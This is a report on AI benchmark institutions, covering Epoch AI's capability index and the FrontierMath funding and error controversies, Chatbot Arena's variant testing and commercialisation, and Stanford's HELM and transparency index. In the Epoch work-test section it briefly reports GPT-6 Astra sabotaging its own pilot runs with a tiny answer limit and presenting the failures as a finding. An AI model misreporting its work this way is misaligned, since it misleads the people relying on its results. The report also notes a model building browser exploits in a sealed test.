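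Nobody knows these values beforehand, so Epoch estimates all of them at once from the table of scores. Models that have taken several benchmarks make it possible to compare the benchmarks. If the same models do well on one test and badly on another, the fit assigns the second a higher difficulty. Epoch can then compare a model that took only the hard test with one that took only the easy one. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to enter the index.

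The units are arbitrary. Adding ten to every C and D would leave the predicted scores unchanged, as would doubling them all and halving every slope. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026. This does not make it 16% more capable than GPT-5, because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. Epoch had just adopted a Bayesian method, which yields probabilities for comparisons between models. The method gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5.

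*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, acknowledges that one number cannot describe a model fully. Google DeepMind funded the paper and some of its researchers helped to write it, though Epoch has full rights over the index. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee showed that the overall score can hide differences between fields. Astra led the overall index by 166 to Claude Fable 5.1's 164 (Epoch later gave Astra 169), but Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on a version restricted to software engineering.

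A perfect score would imply infinite capability under the formula, so Epoch clips scores to between 0.1% and 99.9%. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, objects that the choice of limit affects the results. It might, because on ARC-AGI alone, a score of 99.9% corresponds to a capability 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99% corresponds to only 22 points above it. A model's other scores dampen the effect, but the models whose ranking people care about are those near the top of many tests.

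The index also has the faults of its benchmarks, most of which other people made. If developers train towards popular tests, they raise both their scores and the index. Epoch can correct for a test's difficulty, but it cannot correct for a test that has leaked to every leading lab.

### Whether progress has accelerated

In April 2026 Epoch AI examined whether AI progress had sped up since 2023, using the index and three other measures: METR's time horizon, a mathematics index and an index based on WeirdML. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier results on each measure and compared how well they predicted later results, mainly those from the next six months.

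Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The curve that did best across them was a pair of straight lines, one for older models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer. Reasoning models started higher and improved roughly two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that Epoch suggests recent training has not focused on. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change reliably.

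Several other accelerating curves fitted almost as well as the two lines, so Epoch could not determine the growth rate. This matters for forecasts because two straight lines describe a single change of pace, whereas an exponential curve on the same scale means that the pace keeps increasing. A bend in the index might also come from its artificial units, although METR's horizons, which are based on human working time, bend as well. Epoch's caution about work that software cannot easily check applies here too, but WeirdML is a programming test, so ease of checking can't fully explain where progress sped up.

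Fable 5.2's November score was above the earlier trend for reasoning models. Bogaart and colleagues called it "just one data point", which seems right.

### Testing models on Epoch's own work

Epoch has also tested whether high scores translate into useful work. In *How close is AI to taking my job?*, the researcher Anson Ho gave AI agents some of his own tasks, and they failed all of them. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a larger test, which covers five categories of Epoch's regular work, including graphic design and planning research. Models have to gather context and use tools as an employee would, and people grade the results against the requirements Epoch would apply to its staff. A model that meets every requirement could take over the task.

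In October the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues stress that this is still a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of that work if a person had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the answer length limit so low that 22% of runs returned nothing, then presented the failures as a key finding about the models. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch's style to follow.

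The November 2026 test included newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on the ECI. Two Claude models reached contractor level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

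The gap between two models with nearly equal index scores is good evidence that the ECI doesn't capture something employers would care about. It is harder to say how large the gap is elsewhere, since the tasks come from one small organisation with its own tastes. Epoch also removes tasks that AI can now do, such as a basic chart-making task that Fable 5.1 usually gets right first time. That makes sense for finding out what AI still can't do, but the remaining tasks are harder, so the average score will understate progress from one edition to the next.

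### Models outside public view

Epoch has the most freedom with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Bogaart and colleagues report that Epoch had one of them, GLM 5.3, attack the Firefox browser in a sealed environment. Using security fixes that had not yet reached users, the model built working attacks on six recent versions for about $1,000 each, but it failed against Chrome. Epoch didn't need any developer's approval for the experiment, and no developer could have stopped it by withdrawing access.

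Epoch can measure almost nothing about a model that a lab has not released. Benchmark scores become available when the lab releases the model or chooses to share them. Satellite images may show the data centre long before then, but they cannot show whether its chips are training a new model, serving customers or helping the lab's own researchers.

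## FrontierMath: a mathematics benchmark paid for by OpenAI

Epoch AI needed a lab's money for FrontierMath, its best-known benchmark, and accepted conditions it later regretted. FrontierMath contains several hundred unpublished mathematics problems by more than 60 mathematicians. A typical problem takes a specialist hours, and the hardest take days. Epoch introduced the benchmark in a paper in November 2024 without naming a sponsor. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25% of the problems. No earlier model had solved more than 2%. Epoch acknowledged OpenAI's support the same day, and a month later explained that OpenAI owned the problems and had most of the solutions.

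### What OpenAI paid for

Older mathematics tests had become too easy to separate the best models, so Epoch wanted problems that could not have been in any model's training data. According to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), the original set had three tiers. The first resembles hard undergraduate and olympiad problems, and the third resembles the exploratory research of a new doctoral student. The mathematician Terence Tao looked at some of the hardest problems and thought AI might not be able to solve them for several years. Each answer is a number or another mathematical object that a program can check. This makes scoring easy, but a model can also get credit for an answer it reached through a numerical shortcut or an unjustified assumption.

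Problems like these are expensive. The investor Nat Friedman funded a pilot, and Epoch approached several possible funders before it reached an agreement with OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* set out the terms in January 2025. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them all. It has the statements and solutions for all but 50, which were to form a holdout set for which OpenAI would receive only the statements. Epoch may test any model on the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the questions or answers to anyone else.

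The agreement also barred Epoch from publicly disclosing OpenAI's involvement without permission. Epoch asked for permission before the November announcement but received it only shortly before OpenAI announced o3. Epoch was always free to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying for their work, but many of them never heard this. Epoch had only a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train models on the material.

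### The complaints of January 2025

The December disclosure was a single sentence in the fifth version of the paper: "We gratefully acknowledge OpenAI for their support in creating the benchmark" (quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*). Readers could not have learned from this that OpenAI had commissioned the problems or that it had the answers.

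In January a contractor on the project complained on the forum LessWrong that Epoch had not told the mathematicians about OpenAI's involvement. They had signed agreements to keep the problems secret, and most had assumed that only Epoch would use them. Some would probably have refused to work for an AI company, or asked for more money than they would accept from a nonprofit. Commenters added that people who thought they were helping to warn about AI progress had given a lab a goal to work toward. The complaint seems justified even if OpenAI never misused the problems, because the mathematicians had to decide whether to take part without knowing who would get their work.

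Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised and wrote that Epoch should have pushed harder for openness from the start. In the same reply, Besiroglu defended the benchmark, saying that a holdout set unseen by OpenAI "enables us to independently verify model capabilities". But Epoch was still building that set. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed OpenAI's score but wrote that Epoch "can't vouch for it" until it had tested the model on the holdout problems "we are developing". Epoch's formal statement confirmed that the set was unfinished and conceded that OpenAI would see the problem statements, so Besiroglu's description of the set as unseen was too strong.

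The critic Gary Marcus called the presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful" (Meyer, 2025, *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*). He wanted OpenAI to disclose whether it had trained on the problems, directly or indirectly. Nat McAleese of OpenAI replied to the general criticism on social media, saying that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o3 at all. The timing lends this some support, since OpenAI used a version of the benchmark from 26 November, less than four weeks before the announcement. But OpenAI may have received some of the problems earlier, and outsiders had no way to check.

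### How access can raise a score without training

OpenAI would still have had an advantage even if it had promised not to train on the problems and kept that promise. A lab developing a model tries many versions, with different training data, settings or tools, and keeps those that score best. If it can run FrontierMath as often as it likes, it will tend to keep versions that happen to suit those problems.

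Suppose a lab has 20 versions of a model, all equally good, and each would solve 20% of a very large pool of such problems. On a test of 180 problems, the standard error of each score is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 180), or about 3 percentage points. If the versions' errors are independent, the best of the 20 scores will on average be about 1.9 standard errors too high, which makes it nearly 26%. On fresh problems the winning version would drop back to 20%. The effect is smaller in practice, because versions of the same model mostly find the same problems hard. (A related kind of selection later caused trouble for Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard.)

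A lab that has read the problems can also buy or generate similar ones for training, and it knows which fields of mathematics to concentrate on, while rivals without access have to guess.

### What a holdout set can prove

A holdout set should expose this kind of inflation, because the lab cannot check its versions against answers it does not have. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend such sets in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, with organisations outside the frontier labs managing them under strict access controls.

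Fifty problems are not many when scores are low, though. Suppose a model scores 25% on the shared problems, but its real ability may be only 15%. On 50 problems, it would average 12 or 13 right answers if its real ability is 25%, and 7 or 8 if it is 15%. Ten right answers would barely help to tell which is true, because that result has a probability of about 10% in the first case and 9% in the second.

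The planned set was also less secure than a fully secret one, because with the problem statements OpenAI could in principle have paid mathematicians to solve the problems. Epoch got better terms for Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level problems that it added in July 2025, also with OpenAI's funding. Two of the problems are public. OpenAI has the statements and solutions for 28 of the other 48, and Epoch withholds both for the remaining 20.

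Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved eight of the 48 problems at least once over two runs. These were five of the 20 problems that OpenAI had never received (25%) and three of the 28 it had received (11%). If access made no difference and the two groups were equally hard, five or more of the eight would fall among the problems OpenAI had never received about 18% of the time by chance. The results therefore show no sign that access helped GPT-5 Pro, although eight solved problems are too few to rule out a small advantage. They are only indirect evidence about o3, an earlier model tested on other problems.

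If a lab trains heavily on problems in the FrontierMath style, the model's scores on the shared and the hidden problems will rise together, even if the holdout set is large. High scores on the hidden problems would show that the model can solve questions of that type, but it may still be much worse at other mathematics.

### Epoch's test of the released o3

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and in Epoch's own test the model solved about 10% of the problems. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* points out that the results OpenAI published in December had included a lower-bound score that matched Epoch's. OpenAI had therefore not hidden the weaker result, though it used the 25% score in its marketing.

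Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives three possible reasons for the gap. OpenAI may have used a more powerful scaffold or given the model more computing power for each problem, and it tested on 180 problems while Epoch used 290. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested o3 on a different benchmark before its release, added that the public o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and product use.

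Luck is unlikely to explain the gap, since the standard errors of the two scores are only about 3.2 and 1.8 points. The new problems probably don't explain all of it either. A score of 25% on 180 problems is about 45 right answers. If the later set kept those problems, the same 45 answers would have given o3 nearly 16% even if it had failed every new problem. Much of the difference therefore probably came from the computing power, the scaffold or the model.

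The lower score is not evidence that OpenAI cheated in December. OpenAI already had most of Epoch's 290 problems, so any benefit from access could have raised the score Epoch measured too. But Epoch had no part in the December test, and the 25% remains OpenAI's own figure. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* reports that OpenAI's models took the first four places in Epoch's results that April, with the small o4-mini on top at 15% to 19%.

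### Errors in 42% of the problems

Secrecy had also hidden mistakes in the benchmark. In January 2026 Epoch found that its grading program had been rejecting correct answers to one Tier 4 problem and that another problem was misstated. According to 量子位, OpenAI also found more errors than it had expected while testing its models. Epoch then began an OpenAI-funded audit of the whole set, in which GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 flagged suspicious problems for mathematicians to review.

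In May, Epoch AI warned in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that the AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The final figure was 42%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the page for the version released on 12 June 2026. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which left 338 of the original 350.

This is a serious failing in a benchmark that people had cited for a year and a half as a measure of AI's mathematical ability. Other mathematicians would probably have caught many of the errors sooner if they had been able to read the problems, but OpenAI's ownership and the need to keep the questions out of training data prevented that. OpenAI's access helped here, because it gave a second organisation the chance to notice the errors. But the same company had commissioned the benchmark, competed on it and paid to have it corrected.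 Using a rival's model and human reviewers makes a bias towards OpenAI less likely, though outsiders still cannot inspect most of the corrections.

In October 2026 Epoch started to audit other benchmarks as well. The project, Benchmark Reviews, is meant to provide a consistent source of information on benchmark quality (Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

### What Epoch now discloses

In January 2025, Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose both publicly. Its benchmark pages now state that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists three paid projects for OpenAI: the original benchmark, the 2026 audit and a verifier for a newer set of problems. Most of Epoch's money comes from grants and donations, and the page gives amounts for nearly all of those, but none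 for the OpenAI contracts.

Epoch was more open about a payment from another lab. When xAI paid for a test of its model Grok 4 in July 2025, Epoch disclosed the fee and the free computing credits, and said that it had signed no non-disclosure agreement and would publish the result whatever it was. Grok 4 scored 2% on Tier 4, which may be somewhat too low because connection errors affected 8 of the 48 attempts and Epoch generally marked such attempts as wrong. Publishing such a poor score for a paying customer is better evidence of editorial freedom than the promise to publish, although xAI had much less control over that test than OpenAI had over FrontierMath.

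### From 2% to 98%

Models have improved so quickly that FrontierMath now barely separates the best of them. The scores below come from different sets of problems, so only the last three are directly comparable.

| Model | Problems | Score | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 before release (December 2024) | 180 from Tiers 1–3 | 25% | OpenAI |
| o3 as released (April 2025) | 290 from Tiers 1–3 | about 10% | Epoch |
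| Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | 48 from Tier 4 | 19% | Epoch |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | Tier 4, corrected | about 75% | Epoch |
| Claude Fable 5 (2026) | Tier 4, corrected | 88% | Epoch |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Tier 4, corrected | 98% | OpenAI |

The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5* gives the figures for those two models. Anthropic's model did much better than OpenAI's even though Anthropic did not have OpenAI's access to the solutions. A lab therefore does not need that access to get a very high score, and any advantage OpenAI still had was smaller than the other differences between the two models. This is weaker evidence about 2024, when an edge of a few points would have mattered more.

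The 98% comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* and corresponds to 40 of the 41 private problems in the corrected Tier 4. In September 2026 Epoch declared the tier saturated, because AI models had solved every problem in it at least once. Astra had solved the last one. Jay Pantone of Marquette University, who wrote the problem, said that AI had previously looked for numerical shortcuts, but that Astra's solution was quite close to Pantone's own.

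### Problems without an answer key

Epoch's newer benchmark, Open Problems, avoids the dispute over solutions by using problems that nobody has solved. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page names the pilot's sponsor, the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences, at the top. Each problem comes with a verifier, a program that checks a proposed answer. Epoch is the sole owner of the benchmark and sells verifier access to anyone who wants it. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, OpenAI was the only buyer at the full launch in July 2026.

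This arrangement is much better than the first. A lab cannot memorise a solution that does not exist, so a success is informative even if the lab had every verifier. But a lab with a verifier can make thousands of private attempts and announce only the ones that worked. Epoch's own tests give each model four attempts per problem with a fixed output limit.

Adamczewski and Bloom deal with selective reporting more directly in *FrontierMath Erdős*. They chose 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős and gave each of five models a budget of $300 per problem. To succeed, a model had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the others solved none. The conjectures were already public and Lean is free, so a lab can check a proof without buying anything from Epoch.

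## Chatbot Arena: a university project that became a company

Chatbot Arena ranks AI models by asking ordinary users which of two answers they prefer, so it has no answer key for a lab to obtain. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started it in 2023, and it became one of the most cited rankings in the field. By April 2025, people were judging billions of dollars of investment by its scores (Willison, 2025, *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*). That month its operators announced a company, LMArena, which they renamed Arena in January 2026. AI labs now pay Arena to evaluate their models, and Arena also ranks those labs' models publicly.

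### From votes to ratings

A visitor types any prompt and gets answers from two models, labelled only A and B. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes the four voting buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad. The site picks the two models and reveals their names only after the vote, so a model's reputation cannot sway the voter. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) analysed the platform's first 240,000 or so votes and found that they agreed well with expert raters' judgements.

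A simple win rate would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method also used in sport and online gaming. It gives every AI model a rating R, such that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400)).

If the ratings are equal, the exponent is zero and the probability is 50%. If A is 100 points ahead, 10^(−0.25) is about 0.56 and 1 / 1.56 is 64%, so A should win about 64 of every 100 battles, leaving ties aside. A ten-point lead gives A a 51.4% chance of winning, an advantage no individual user would notice.

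Software finds the ratings that make all the recorded votes most probable. These ratings can be used to compare two models that voters have never compared directly. If A is 100 points above B, and B is 100 above C, the formula gives A a 76% chance of beating C. This works only if preferences are consistent in this way and a chain of battles links every model to every other.

The ratings measure what users like, and users may like a friendly or well-formatted answer that is wrong. Arena tries to filter out the effect of style and formatting in a version of the ranking called "style control". Users' standards also change, and *AI Isn't Getting Dumber* presents evidence that they have risen. Changing standards should not distort comparisons within a battle, where one person judges both answers, but they are a reason not to read a rating as an absolute grade.

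### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 Meta launched its Llama 4 models. In an announcement that Willison reproduces, it advertised Llama 4 Maverick with "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". (Elo is the chess rating system that Arena originally used.) According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, this version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the Maverick that people could download was a different model, and users soon noticed that it didn't give the expressive, emoji-filled answers they had seen in the battles.

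Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's battles. In them, the model's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoji, The Decoder reported. Arena ranked the released version 32nd, according to a user's post in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

Arena's rules had not specifically forbidden customised models, as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out, and Meta had labelled its entry experimental. In a statement that Willison quotes, Arena replied that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. Meta and Arena both seem to have been at fault. Meta's wording was accurate, but few readers would have guessed that the score belonged to a model they could not get, and Arena had put that model on a public leaderboard.

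### Private tests of many variants

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) argued that the problem went well beyond one model. It combined several sources covering two million battles, 243 models and 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. The paper discloses that eight of its 13 authors worked at Cohere, an AI company with models on the leaderboard.

The best-known finding by Singh and colleagues concerns unreleased models, which labs could enter under anonymous labels. Labs learned how each variant scored and did not have to publish the scores of those they dropped. In battles collected between January and March 2025, the researchers identified 27 private variants from Meta, all tested shortly before Llama 4's release, and ten from Google. Arena's separate vision leaderboard had another 16 from Meta. The researchers found none from academic labs.

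Publishing only the best of many scores inflates a rating, just as picking the best of many versions would inflate a FrontierMath score. Suppose equally good variants each get 1,000 votes against opponents of equal strength. The standard error of its win rate is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or 1.6 percentage points. Near 50%, a percentage point of win rate corresponds to about seven rating points, so the standard error of the rating is about 11 points. The published score will on average be

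true rating + m(n) × standard error,

where m(n) is the average maximum of n independent draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.5 for ten draws, 2.0 for 27 and 2.2 for 50. The best of 27 identical variants would therefore come out about 22 points too high.

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site by entering two identical copies of a small Cohere model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the gap was statistical noise. That is true, but a lab that can choose between two scores benefits from the noise.

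The size of the benefit is harder to establish. Singh and colleagues report a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in the summary of their simulations, but about 50 points from 20 in their main text. Arena objected that these figures depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differ. It estimated the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said new votes would then shrink it to zero. The formula above gives 14 points for the same case, so Arena's estimate is plausible for variants of equal quality.

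In practice, though, a lab's variants are not equally good. Suppose their true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, and each again gets 1,000 votes. The top scorer of 27 will then be about 46 points above the average variant. About 11 of those points are luck and will disappear with new votes, but the other 35 will remain because Arena's voters really do prefer that variant. Arena considers this good, because a benchmark should help labs find their best models. That argument holds only to the extent that Arena's voters reward what makes a model better in general, and the Llama 4 episode is a reason to doubt that they always do. A rival that enters only one variant also gets none of the 46 points.

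Arena denied giving large labs special treatment. It had published a policy on unreleased models in March 2024, any provider could submit as many variants as capacity allowed, and it had tested nine variants for Cohere itself in 2025. But it promised to state explicitly that every provider may test several variants, which suggests that the old policy had not made this clear and a small lab might well not have known to ask.

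### Who received the users' data

Labs also receive many of the prompts that people type, because the site sends those prompts to the labs' servers for an answer. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the Arena data and Google 19.2%. All 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%, and another 41 models, whose developers had released more than the weights, had received 8.9%. A lab's share increases if it has private variants on the site or if the site picks its models for battles more often. On some days the rate at which the site picked a model reached 34% for a Google or OpenAI model, but it never exceeded 3.3% for one from the startup Reka.

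Arena objected that open models' share was 40.9%, and that the critics had left out well-known open-weight models such as Llama. The paper's two figures for open models add up to 38.6%, so the two sides differ mainly in what they call open. Arena acknowledged that it shows the best models more often, and said it does so to improve users' experience.

The data could help a lab raise its score. Singh and colleagues trained versions of one model on different mixtures of examples. When Arena data made up 70% of the mixture, the model won 49.9% of comparisons on the ArenaHard test, up from 23.5% with none. The gains on other tasks were limited. Arena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses an AI judge instead of human voters. Models' scores on ArenaHard and Arena have a correlation of 98.6%, but a model trained for one could still gain less on the other. The experiment is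 decent evidence that a model can learn from Arena data what Arena's users ask for, but weaker evidence about how much its public rating would rise.

### The rules since then

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. The table sets them beside the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, its current policy.

| Recommendation in 2025 | Arena's rule in 2026 |
|---|---|
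| Publish every private score, with no retraction | Labs get private scores and may withdraw an unreleased model |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | Several variants allowed, subject to capacity |
| Retire equal shares of closed and open models | No quotas |
| Choose battles to reduce uncertainty in the ratings | Usually equal chances for public models, with adjustments |
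| List every retired model | Public list of models retired from battles |

Arena thus accepted the demand for a list but not the two demands that would have limited selective publication, though it did adopt other safeguards. If a lab tested a model anonymously before release, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. This is stricter than its first proposal, which applied only to labs that had tested more than ten models in parallel. A lab that wants a score on the leaderboard before general release must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. This rule addresses what happened with Llama 4.

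Arena also changed how it displays uncertainty. It now shows a "rank spread" beside each model's rank, which gives the best and worst places the model could hold given the confidence intervals. For example, the spread shows when a model ranked first might actually be fourth.

### From Berkeley to venture capital

Chatbot Arena began as one of several projects of LMSYS, a research collective with roots at Berkeley. In September 2024, LMSYS gave it a separate website, partly to make it more independent (*Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena*, 2024). The project became a company, LMArena, in April 2025. LMArena explained that some of the team had graduated and wanted to keep working on the project. The company had not settled on a business model, but knew that AI companies wanted neutral evaluations. It promised that the leaderboard would never be biased towards or against any provider.

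Three rounds of investment followed within 18 months.

| Date | Amount raised | Lead investors | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | $100 million | Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), UC Investments | about $600 million |
| January 2026 | $150 million | Felicis, UC Investments | $1.7 billion |
| October 2026 | $200 million | Lightspeed, Khosla Ventures | $3.1 billion |

The first two rows come from company announcements (LMArena; LMArena, 2026), and the third from *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). The earliest valuation is inferred from the company's remark that its value had nearly tripled by January. UC Investments manages money for the University of California, so the university where the project began now has a financial stake in the company.

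In September 2025 the company started selling a service called AI Evaluations, which gives customers detailed analysis of how users respond to their models, samples of the feedback and guaranteed delivery times. Customers pay according to the number of battles, votes and prompts they use (Sacra, *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*), while the users who cast the votes are unpaid. Annualised revenue passed $30 million in December 2025. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it reached $100 million by June 2026 and that the chief executive describes this income as consumption-based and not recurring, which means labs pay only when they test.

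### What the money changed

The practices that Singh and colleagues criticised began before Arena had venture funding. Meta tested its 27 variants in March 2025, before Arena had announced a company or sold anything. While it was still a university project, Arena needed labs to supply their newest models, and the labs wanted the feedback.

But Arena now has a financial reason to keep those practices. A limit of three private variants would once have cost it little, but could now reduce its revenue because it earns more when labs test more. Publishing every private score would probably also discourage customers. Arena's investors paid a price based on rapid growth, and the labs are an obvious source of that growth.

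Arena says it works with OpenAI, Google and xAI, among others. TechCrunch (2026) asked in a podcast how Arena can be neutral when the companies it ranks are "also their backers", though "customers" would be more accurate, since none of the three funding announcements names a frontier lab as an investor. Favouring one customer would anger its rivals, which gives Arena some protection that FrontierMath, with its single sponsor, did not have. Arena also has a strong commercial reason to stay credible, because labs would pay much less for rankings that nobody believed. These pressures discourage open favouritism towards one company much more than they discourage rules that suit all large customers at the expense of small labs and the public.

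Arena promises to rank every public model by the same method, regardless of Arena's commercial interests. Once it starts testing a public model, it does not let the lab stop the test or withhold the score. In October 2026 it extended its rankings to alignment, which covers whether models take actions nobody requested, attribute statements to the wrong source or falsely report that they have finished a task. IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese report on the funding, notes that several OpenAI models were near the top of the preliminary ranking, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 sixth. A low alignment ranking could hurt a paying customer more than a slightly lower score for style.

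Arena publishes its ranking code, so outsiders can check how it calculates rankings, but they can check few of the votes. LMArena's *Fueling the World’s Most Trusted AI Evaluation Platform* reports 50 million votes since the company's first funding round and 145,000 battles released as open data, equal to about 0.3% of the vote count.

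## Stanford's scorecards of models, companies and the field

Stanford University, unlike Berkeley, has kept its best-known AI measurements inside the university. HELM, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), compares AI models on a common set of tests. CRFM's Foundation Model Transparency Index grades companies on what they disclose about their foundation models, the large general-purpose models that people adapt for many uses. The AI Index, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), is an annual report on the whole field.

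### HELM's grid of tests

Before CRFM released HELM in November 2022, developers mostly chose which test results to publish. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) defines 16 core scenarios, each a combination of a task, a domain and a language, such as summarising news articles in English. Until then, models had results on an average of only 18% of these scenarios, or about three, so people were comparing many models on very little shared evidence. CRFM ran the tests itself and raised the average to 96%.

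For each scenario, CRFM tried to measure seven things: accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches its success rate. If a model is 90% confident in each of 100 answers and gets 70 right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points, which its accuracy score alone would not show. CRFM measured 98 of the 112 combinations of its 16 scenarios and seven metrics.

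CRFM tested every model under the same conditions. This makes the scores comparable, though a standard prompt may understate the ability of a model that works better with a different prompt.

CRFM could evaluate any model it could query. *HELM Lite* (Liang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) describes HELM's original goal as evaluating "all the language models we had access to". A company could therefore keep a model out of HELM by withholding access, but it had no say over the results if CRFM could query the model.

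Outsiders can check HELM more thoroughly than METR's time horizons or FrontierMath, because Stanford's CRFM publishes every prompt and response. Its *Reproducing Leaderboards* gives instructions for rerunning the tests. But publishing the questions also makes it easy to train models on them. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) describes "cheating" models that researchers deliberately trained on the test questions of all ten scenarios in HELM Lite, a smaller version of HELM from December 2023.

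Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025) was open to checking but still needed a correction, dated 3 June 2026. On two of its benchmarks, a bug had removed the passages that some questions were about, so models had to answer without them. CRFM built the leaderboard with the company Arabic.ai, whose model came first with a mean score of 0.86, ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with 0.82. Anyone can rerun the tests to check the scores, but a rerun cannot show whether the choice of benchmarks favoured Arabic.ai.

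According to Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers have maintained HELM since 1 June 2026, and CRFM will add no new features or evaluations. Some tests may stop working as companies change their software or withdraw old models. HELM avoided Arena's conflict of interest, but it now does not meet Adan and colleagues' condition of continuity.

### How the Transparency Index scores companies

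The Foundation Model Transparency Index has 100 yes-or-no indicators, and a company gets one point for each on which it has disclosed enough. In the latest edition, 34 indicators cover the resources that went into a model, such as data and computing power; 30 cover the model itself; and 36 cover its use. One indicator is whether the company has disclosed the amount of compute used in the final training run.

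*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team asks companies to file a report that addresses every indicator. Two researchers then score each answer independently. In 2025 they agreed on 89.4% of 1,300 scores and settled the rest by discussion. Each company sees its provisional scores and can clarify its answers or disclose more. In 2025 this raised the average score by almost ten points, and the score of AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, by 19.

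| Edition | Companies scored | Who prepared the reports | Mean score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | The index team | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | The companies | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Seven companies; the index team for the other six | 41 | 95 |

Much of the rise in 2024 came from the change in method. In 2023 the team used only information that was already public. In 2024 companies wrote their own reports, in which they released new information on 16.6 indicators on average. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) credits the index, along with other interventions, with driving improvements in transparency. That credit is fair, since companies published the new information in reports they wrote for the index. The rise is weaker evidence that companies would have become more open without the index.

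### Why the average fell in 2025

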